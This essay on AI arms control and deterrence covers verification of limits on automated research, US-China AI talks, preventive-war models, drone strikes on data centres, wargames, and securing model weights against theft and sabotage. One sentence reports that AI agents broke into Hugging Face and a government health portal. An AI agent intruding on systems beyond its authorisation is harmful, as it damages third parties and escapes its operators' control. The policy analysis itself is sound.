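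### How much automated research would cross the line?

By 2026 labs were reporting that AI systems did part of their research under human supervision. Hendrycks and Khoja's definition allows this because it covers only "fully autonomous" research and excludes AI-assisted research. Read literally, it sets the limit at 100% automation, so a lab could stay below it indefinitely by having one employee approve every step.

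It is hard to choose a lower figure because most of the acceleration comes as the last of the work is automated. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research can go at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating a quarter of the work speeds research up by at most a third, and automating half at most doubles its pace. The limit is ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The real gains would be smaller, because experiments also take time on scarce chips. A red line at 50% would forbid something fairly mild, while one at 90% might leave little time before research became much faster.

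Labs would also have to agree on what s measures. It could be hours saved, code written or decisions made, and these may give very different values within one company. Someone who approves 200 AI-designed experiments a day is formally a supervisor, but can't have thought hard about many of them. A foreign government could learn the true value only from internal records or a well-placed employee. Even the lab's own government might have to rely on what the company reports.

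Governments could instead limit something they can count, such as the number of chips running AI agents on internal research. That would be easier to check, though less closely related to the danger. American and Soviet negotiators made a similar choice in the 1972 SALT agreement. They limited missile launchers because each country could count the other's silos by satellite, but both countries then put several warheads on each missile.

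### Ways of checking, and how far they have got

The simplest remedy is for each government to declare its large data centres and what they are for. Rivals would check the list against satellite photographs, power use and chip sales. Any undeclared site would break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to find out what went on inside it. Analysts already do much of this monitoring without anyone's permission, but no agreement obliges the United States or China to declare its AI sites to the other.

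A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting its secret key. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that estimates location from such delays. Location checking is the most developed of the remedies, but it works only on chips that have the feature, and it shows where a chip is, not how it is used. Beijing is also suspicious of such features. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and back doors in its H20 chips.

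To learn what chips are being used for, inspectors need closer access to them. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that a lab can later prove to an inspector which training run produced it. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a site's chips were working on a forbidden run, 300 chosen at random would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But Shavit's method deals with large training runs and would reveal much less about AI agents doing research.

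Labs and governments will not let a rival's inspectors read their code. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore suggest, as a speculative idea, that an AI system could read the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on similar devices for nuclear inspections, which would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a red or green light. They built prototypes but never used them under an agreement. The owner has to be sure that such a device leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner hasn't rigged it. Both would be harder to ensure with an AI inspector, because nobody can yet predict everything a large model will do, and the lab under inspection would know a lot about how to fool one.

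Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on verification promising. In the RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are also hopeful in the long run, and describe six largely independent methods, from security features in chips to programmes for whistleblowers. They warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments will not hurry to build them without a strong reason, which they expect deterrence to provide.

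### The dead zone and the cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments can control AI by treaty, even with good instruments. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections are either too shallow to catch cheating or too intrusive for states to accept. Civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look closely to tell them apart. Because AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close look would expose both commercial and military secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because its infrastructure is visible and it is used in only a small part of the economy, so inspectors can visit an enrichment plant without learning how a country's banks or hospitals work.

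They would try to make military uses of AI recognisable rather than control AI as such. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree common standards to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. These might include verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments would pay more for compliant products and help cover compliance costs, and companies that stayed out could lose access to lucrative markets.

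Rivals have formed a club like this before. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed common rules for selling nuclear technology. The two superpowers cooperated despite the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. A cartel also suits AI in one respect, because it could include the handful of companies that train the most capable models, whereas a treaty among governments would leave them out.

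The weak point of marking military systems is that armies can cheat by leaving the mark off, so an unmarked system could be civilian or military. Armies would gain most by hiding the systems that their rivals most want to recognise. Open-weight models make cheating easier, because an army can download one and adapt it without telling the company that trained it. The cartel would also do little about a recursion, because a company could carry one out in a civilian data centre, with civilian staff and chips, and still comply with every rule for telling military AI from civilian AI.

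### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed on a much more modest limit, which is to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They reached this agreement in Peru in November 2024, after their first official talks on AI risk, in Switzerland earlier that year, had gone badly. The Chinese delegation at those talks treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

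The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. During trade talks that September, officials held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents.

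*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which agree on nearly everything except the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the State Council "in November". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not imply that the talks concern systems far beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese statement doesn't use it.

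Neither account defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system that made its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would also need a common threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal that year.

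A channel could prevent some false alarms. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. But Beijing would have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The channel also carries only news of accidents, and neither government has promised to tell the other how much research its labs have automated.

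Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat wider aims on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It would be very hard to check anyway, because an outsider cannot tell whether an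 officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

The promised exchange between officials was separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the exchange for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, in the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Whether the exchange took place remains unconfirmed.

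Abiri wants the governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would fit Bessent's plan to compare testing methods and would not require inspectors in data centres. But rules on release would not apply to a model that a lab keeps for its own research, and a recursion would begin with such a model.

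## When a state might strike first

A government that cannot see into a rival's labs, and has no trusted agreement with that rival, may still decide to wait, depending largely on how it expects its own power to change. Political scientists have long studied the decision whether to strike or wait as the problem of preventive war, mostly in relation to rising great powers and nuclear weapons programmes.

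### Why a rising rival cannot promise restraint

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will have little reason to keep them, and no court can force it to. The declining state foresees this and may fight while its chances are still good, even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken. Robert Powell, in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), showed that several seemingly different explanations of war depend on the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

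Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war today and a smaller chance p′ after the shift. War costs the declining state c and the rising state k. Fighting now is worth 100p − c to the declining state. After the shift, the rising state could expect 100(1 − p′) − k from a war, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less. That leaves at most 100p′ + k for the declining state, which therefore does better to fight now if

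100(p − p′) > c + k.

In words, the expected shift, measured in units of the prize, must exceed what the war would cost both sides together.

Let p be 0.7, p′ be 0.3 and each side's cost be 15. Fighting now is worth 55 to the declining state. The best settlement it can hope for later is worth 45, so it attacks. Both sides would do better under a permanent agreement that gave the declining state 60, since the rising state would get 40 instead of the 15 it can expect from war now. But after the shift the rising state could get 55 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 40. If p′ were 0.5, the best later settlement would be worth 65, and the declining state could do better by waiting.

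The speed of the shift matters too. In Powell's model, war breaks out only if the shift from one period to the next exceeds the costs of war. If the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 took four years, each year's shift would be worth 10, against war costs of 30, and the rising state could compensate its rival a little at a time. An intelligence recursion is alarming in this model because it might compress the whole shift into months. If Michael Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, no single shift may be large enough to cause war.

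If a full-scale nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side, the right-hand side of the condition is 2,000, but the left-hand side cannot exceed 100. Preventive war between nuclear powers then makes no sense unless leaders think that coming second is about as bad as being destroyed. A limited attack that seems unlikely to lead to war carries much smaller expected losses, so the temptation to strike is greatest on the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder.

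The problem would disappear if the rising state could make a binding commitment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that AGI might help countries make such commitments. But a commitment that needs AGI to be believable may come too late, because the declining state has to decide whether to strike before its rival has AGI.

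### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

The closest precedents are efforts to stop other countries getting the bomb. In the early 1960s American officials seriously discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Nikita Khrushchev about acting against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or military risk. That September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

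In the model's terms, the State Department expected a small shift and a high cost. Its judgement held up well. The United States lived with a nuclear-armed China, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq never got the reactor working. But in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq switched from a reactor that foreign inspectors could visit to enriching uranium in hidden plants. This route was technically harder and slower, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The raid delayed one route to a weapon but probably hastened Iraq's decision to seek one. A defender of the raid could reply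 that Saddam Hussein might have made that decision anyway, with a working reactor to help him.

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, was a much milder attack. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, but its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from a few months to two years. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service. The agreement restricted the programme far more than Stuxnet had, until the United States withdrew in 2018.

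In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The United States joined in, dropping heavy bombs on Natanz and the buried plant at Fordow and firing cruise missiles from a submarine at a third site, Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Before the attack, international inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes badly damaged the programme, but outsiders knew less about what remained, because Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors and they could not establish where the uranium was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again at the end of February 2026, so nobody can tell how long the delay would have lasted.

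Each of these three attacks delayed a nuclear weapons effort but did not end it, and the attack on Osirak may have made Iraq more determined. In the model, a delay only postpones the shift in power, so the attacker faces the same decision again unless it uses the time for something else, such as reaching an agreement.

"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), a statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps covering 1941 to 2000, found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged widely and if the target was highly autocratic. All three conditions apply to the United States with China as the target, although the two countries last fought in Korea in the 1950s. But the pattern may not hold for AI, and the study includes cases in which a state only considered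 an attack, which are much less alarming than bombing raids.

The precedents are also a biased guide to AI, because Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, whereas the United States and China both do. AI programmes are harder to set back in that a lab can copy a trained model to another site in hours, while Iran had to rebuild its centrifuges one by one. But they also rely on advanced chips from very few factories, which makes them easier to set back. A few months' delay may matter more in AI, where the American lead is only six to eight months.

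### Would governments fight over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which developing AGI could lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms, and find that a state would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

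This second finding reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader, but it makes sense in Fearon's terms. A state that alone has AGI is at its strongest relative to its rivals and can expect to lose that advantage once they catch up. It also knows that the technology works, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger. If the United States reached AGI first, the more dangerous moment might therefore come when China was about to follow.

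Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that there would be a war. They raise the same doubts about superintelligence and sabotage as critics of MAIM, and they also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Yet President Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again if they could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Few governments would see this clearly, because a recursion looks much like ordinary computing.

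They also describe how war could start without a commitment problem. If one country has secretly broken into the other's military networks, the victim may enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is, and both governments could believe they would win. Fearon's 1995 article also covers this kind of disagreement, which can arise because states often have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. The intruder cannot easily correct the victim's mistake, because revealing the break-in would let the victim secure its networks.

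Taiwan increases these risks because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. That seems a more plausible route to conflict than an unprovoked attack on a data centre, since both governments already plan for a war over the island.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that US officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, thinks the government should consider even preventive strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first. Yet the report also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would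 still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If that is right, the shift in power would usually be too slow to justify an attack. The report recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI as well, which would narrow the gap at far less risk than a strike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that MAIM advocates attacks. They compare their work to Cold War writing on mutual assured destruction, which analysed the threat of nuclear war without recommending war. The comparison is fair to their intentions, but a state that wants its threat to deter must be ready to carry it out, and once it has prepared an attack on a rival's AI projects, it can also use it when deterrence has not failed.

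Leaders' beliefs affect nearly every term in the model. Miles Brundage warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state which thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first". Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, infers from RAND's research on preventive attack that if the race makes war more likely only when leaders believe in powerful AI, explaining it to them could itself raise the risk. Clark treats this as a real dilemma, though he notes that most people would immediately say leaders should be informed. Ignorance is a poor safeguard in any case, because leaders who first learn what AI can do during a crisis will have little time to check the claims they hear.

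### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026, bombing a large commercial data centre was mostly a scenario in strategy papers. On 1 March that year, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed all three cases in a statement the next day (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026; Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

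AWS divides each of its data centre regions into at least three separate zones, so that if one fails, the others can take over. Iranian drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption.

Some of the damage was permanent. Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that in September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

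The attack confirms that data centres are physically exposed. According to Chan, AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are no use against drones or missiles. The attack also shows the importance of keeping copies elsewhere. AWS told customers to move to other regions within days, and disruption stayed mostly local, but data held only in the wrecked zone was lost. An AI developer that kept copies of its models at several sites would lose computing power in such an attack, but not the models. Katzke and Futerman point out that the extreme security of a secret superintelligence project would probably confine it to a few sites, making a single military attack more damaging.

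But data centres in the Gulf are within easy reach of Iranian drones, unlike those in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. The AWS sites were also general cloud facilities, which ran banking and delivery apps. A developer might find it much harder to replace a site with hundreds of thousands of the latest AI chips.

The attack provides almost no evidence about whether AI would motivate a state to strike. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that Iran was retaliating against Gulf states for the American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS would not comment on the claim, and an American defence contractor said that classified work stays in facilities inside the United States. Whether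 or not the Guards' claim is true, Iran was already at war and wanted to hurt its enemies. It did not attack to stop a training run or a future shift in power, so we cannot infer from this case whether a government at peace would do so.

### What players recommend in a simulated crisis

No government has yet faced such a decision over AI, so researchers ask people to act it out. In RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, players advise an imaginary American president during a crisis. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, including one called Robot Insurgency, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. The runs took more than 1,400 player-hours in total, which implies about 13 people per run.

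*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks for direct government support. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion.

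Players had to judge whether either claim was true before they could advise on it. Much of their advice concerned the domestic industry. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed about how far to go against China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and one quick enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players' expectations about that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for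 an understanding with Beijing.

This is what the commitment problem would predict, since a larger and more lasting advantage means a larger shift in power. It also suggests that advisers with the same intelligence reports could recommend opposite policies. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage would last. In a real crisis, that assessment might matter more than any other, and companies seeking public money would have an interest in its result.

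Exercises of this kind are weak evidence of what governments would do. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, most wargames described as analytic lack adequate controls and measures of statistical significance, and small numbers of runs are normal. Even if players had recommended the same thing in all six runs, the true rate at which such groups would recommend it could be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that assumes the groups were a random sample.

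Two Moonshots is also limited as a test of beliefs because players brought their own views about first-mover advantage. Those who favoured confronting China may have overstated the advantage to justify a policy they already preferred. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that experts expect the lead to last ten years and the other half six months. The players also advised only the American government. China's decision was scripted, so nobody on the Chinese side could respond to American moves, misread them or back down.

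Exercises with players on both sides give conflicting results. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about a race to superintelligence in which countries that fall behind regularly turn to direct military conflict. In the exercises that David Abecassis describes, American and Chinese teams mostly preferred covert sabotage. The difference may come from the rules, the players or the starting positions. In both, players who faced no real consequences were willing to attack a nuclear power, which real leaders have so far been very reluctant to do.

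## Protecting a programme without alarming the rival

A government that wants to keep rivals from attacking its AI programme has to make an attack look like a bad choice. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways of doing so into three strategies: protect and pre-empt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. Each affects a different part of the attacker's calculation. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds and G what success is worth to the attacker. Let k be the cost of mounting the attack, a the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and C the punishment that follows if it does. Attacking makes sense if

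sG > k + aC.

Protection lowers s and raises k, and threats raise C. Reassurance lowers G, because a state that fears a programme less has less to gain by stopping it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 100, s is 10%, k is 1 and C is 50. If the defender is certain to identify the attacker, as it would be after a missile strike, the attacker expects to gain 10 and lose 51. If the chance of identification, a, is only 5%, as it might be for careful sabotage, the expected loss falls to 3.5 and the attack is worth trying. To deter it, the defender would have to lower s below 3.5%, raise a above 18% or lower G below 35.

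### Protection

Protective measures include hardening, concealment and decoys, defences that intercept an attack, and resilience. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. An AI programme therefore needs spare capacity, the means to rebuild and no single point whose loss would stop all its work.

Most of these measures are in place before an attack, so the rival needn't wonder whether the defender will keep its word. But the defender also has to accept their drawbacks in advance, including slower research. Someone who thinks reaching AGI first is extremely valuable will be especially reluctant to accept the delay. The defender also has many targets to protect, including data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models and the researchers, and a defence that leaves one of these exposed may achieve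 little.

Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. He wants teams of specialists to play the attacker and look for the remaining weaknesses, because the most serious ones may not be obvious. The companies that own the facilities may resist the expense if they don't see the need.

Covert attacks are a particular problem because many take few resources. Mueller points out that denial works only if attacking has some downside for the attacker. In the example, an untraceable hacking attempt that lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1 is worth making if it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the attacker can try again the next day.

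The "pre-empt" half of the strategy means destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them. Between the United States and China this could start a major war, and it would convince the victim that its fears were justified.

### Keeping model weights from thieves

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. They are the product of the whole training run, and they are easy to copy. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

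Bombing a data centre delays the leading developer, while stealing its model weights helps a follower catch up. After a bombing, a developer with copies elsewhere still has its model and can rebuild. After a theft, the developer's own copy works as well as before, so it may not notice anything, and nobody can take back the thief's copy. The thief can also train away the model's safeguards, but it needs chips to run the model and may not learn how to train the next one.

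In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 methods of attack, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should keep out.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled individual | Weeks and up to $10,000 |
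| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, so a lab that can keep out ordinary state espionage may still fail once a government makes stealing its model a national priority. Nevo and colleagues thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

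In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, with more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts it close to SL3. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying two terabytes takes less than five hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection but 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company time to notice a theft.

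Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in 2025, uses the RAND levels to set goals for protecting models with dangerous capabilities. It adds that such protection benefits society much less if other developers don't match it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security data centres that would serve the military and intelligence agencies. These documents mostly describe the aims of labs and officials. Labs publish little about how their defences perform against skilled attackers, so outsiders cannot confirm that any lab has reached a given level.

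### Threats of retaliation

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper than protecting everything, since the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But Mueller thinks the threatened harm would have to go beyond the attacker's AI industry. A state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's, since the leader would lose more.

The larger the threatened punishment, the less likely it seems that a government would carry it out over a limited attack. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because even a small chance of their use is frightening. They probably strongly discourage the bombing of American or Chinese AI facilities, but nobody would expect a nuclear reply to a corrupted training run.

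A government can make smaller threats more believable by committing itself in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing. A precise red line also helps, though it shows attackers how much they can get away with. Mueller mentions the option of putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead recommend putting large data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This makes sabotage less dangerous, but it also makes a rival more willing to consider it.

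Defence against covert attack depends on identifying the culprit in time. Predd and colleagues also report on seven RAND games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about job losses and AI safety before physically attacking AI infrastructure. Protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage overlapped, and the players struggled to decide who was responsible soon enough to respond. The scenario was designed to be confusing, so we can't infer from the games how often attribution would fail in a real attack, but the players' difficulties show why better attribution is worth having. Mueller notes that improving it threatens nobody.

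Attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. A saboteur who slows a project by two weeks is hard to deter, but the victim may be able to tolerate the delay.

### Reassurance

Reassuring a rival makes leaving the programme alone more attractive to it. Mueller's examples include joint research by American and Chinese firms, openness that eases fears of American domination, and a multinational project in which American allies could be a moderating influence. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that both governments want to avoid an accidental war and that neither can handle the misuse of AGI alone. They could cooperate on these problems, but only if diplomats make a deliberate effort.

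A government that has spent years describing its AI programme as a bid for leadership will not change its rival's mind with a speech. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words when the two conflict. They may also doubt that promised rewards will last. He therefore prefers benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, such as regular exchanges of technology.

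But a state can't withdraw a reward from a saboteur it hasn't identified. A rival could accept shared technology, use what it learned to find weak points to sabotage, and then deny responsibility. Openness about data centres would also help such a rival choose its targets, although it reassures honest rivals.

### Can weights be safe in an exposed data centre?

MAIM would reassure rivals by leaving data centres open to attack, so that no state can safely pull ahead. It also calls for developers to keep weights out of the hands of terrorists. These aims are compatible because security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that nobody can copy the data, from availability, which means that the system keeps running. A data centre whose weights no thief could reach would still stop if its power supply failed.

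The common protective measures affect theft and sabotage differently.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Covert sabotage | Missile attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting outgoing data | Much harder | Little changed | No change |
| Isolating the site's network | Much harder | Harder | No change |
| Keeping copies at other sites | Easier | Less damaging | Less damaging |
| Air defences | No change | No change | Harder |

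The third row shows that security and resilience can conflict. Nevo and colleagues advise labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, whereas a lab preparing for an air raid would want copies in many places. Encrypted backups reduce the conflict, but a site running a model has to decrypt the weights.

MAIM is hard to reconcile with strong security because spies, saboteurs and thieves get in by many of the same routes. A hacker who wants to corrupt a training run and one who wants to copy the weights both need network access, so isolating the network obstructs both. If a programme reached SL5, its rival would lose most of the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. The rival could still bomb the buildings or cut their power, but these attacks are the most likely to lead to war, and so the hardest to threaten believably.

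A lab could stop at SL3, which should keep out most criminals but not the strongest intelligence services. Those services could then sabotage the model, but they could also steal it. Washington would be giving up its lead for the sake of stability, and it would have to trust whoever stole the weights to guard them better than the lab had.

A programme can therefore secure its weights in an exposed data centre, as long as the exposure is mainly physical. Governments that wanted to keep the milder forms of sabotage available would have to accept a greater risk of theft. Inspectors could provide some of the information that rivals could no longer get by spying, but if they found a forbidden project, their governments would still need a way to stop it.

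Mueller also doubts that the United States could make itself vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, because its AI industry is huge, partly duplicated and privately owned. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to prevent misbehaviour. A few nuclear warheads can do that much damage to a country, but a few cyberattacks probably can't do enough to the American AI industry.

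### Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller propose protecting the programme through an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Riding out a nuclear attack meant absorbing it with enough weapons left to retaliate. A government that could do this did not need to fire at the first warning.

RAND's September podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) applies its argument to any advanced AI with capabilities similar to AGI's, so the argument doesn't depend on an exact definition of AGI. It raises the concern that governments will behave unpredictably because everything depends on expectations about the future.

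According to an unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the paper it reviews questions five assumptions behind an all-out race: that the United States will reach AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals won't attack beforehand, that the advantage will last, and that society will cope with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but a policy that needs all five is fragile. If each independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only about 33%.

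Rideout has two main parts. The first is making the AI industry resilient, which lowers s because a rival has to disable much more to stop American progress. The second is quickly developing countermeasures against new AI-enabled weapons, which lowers G because a country that can counter what its rival invents has less to fear from the rival's success.

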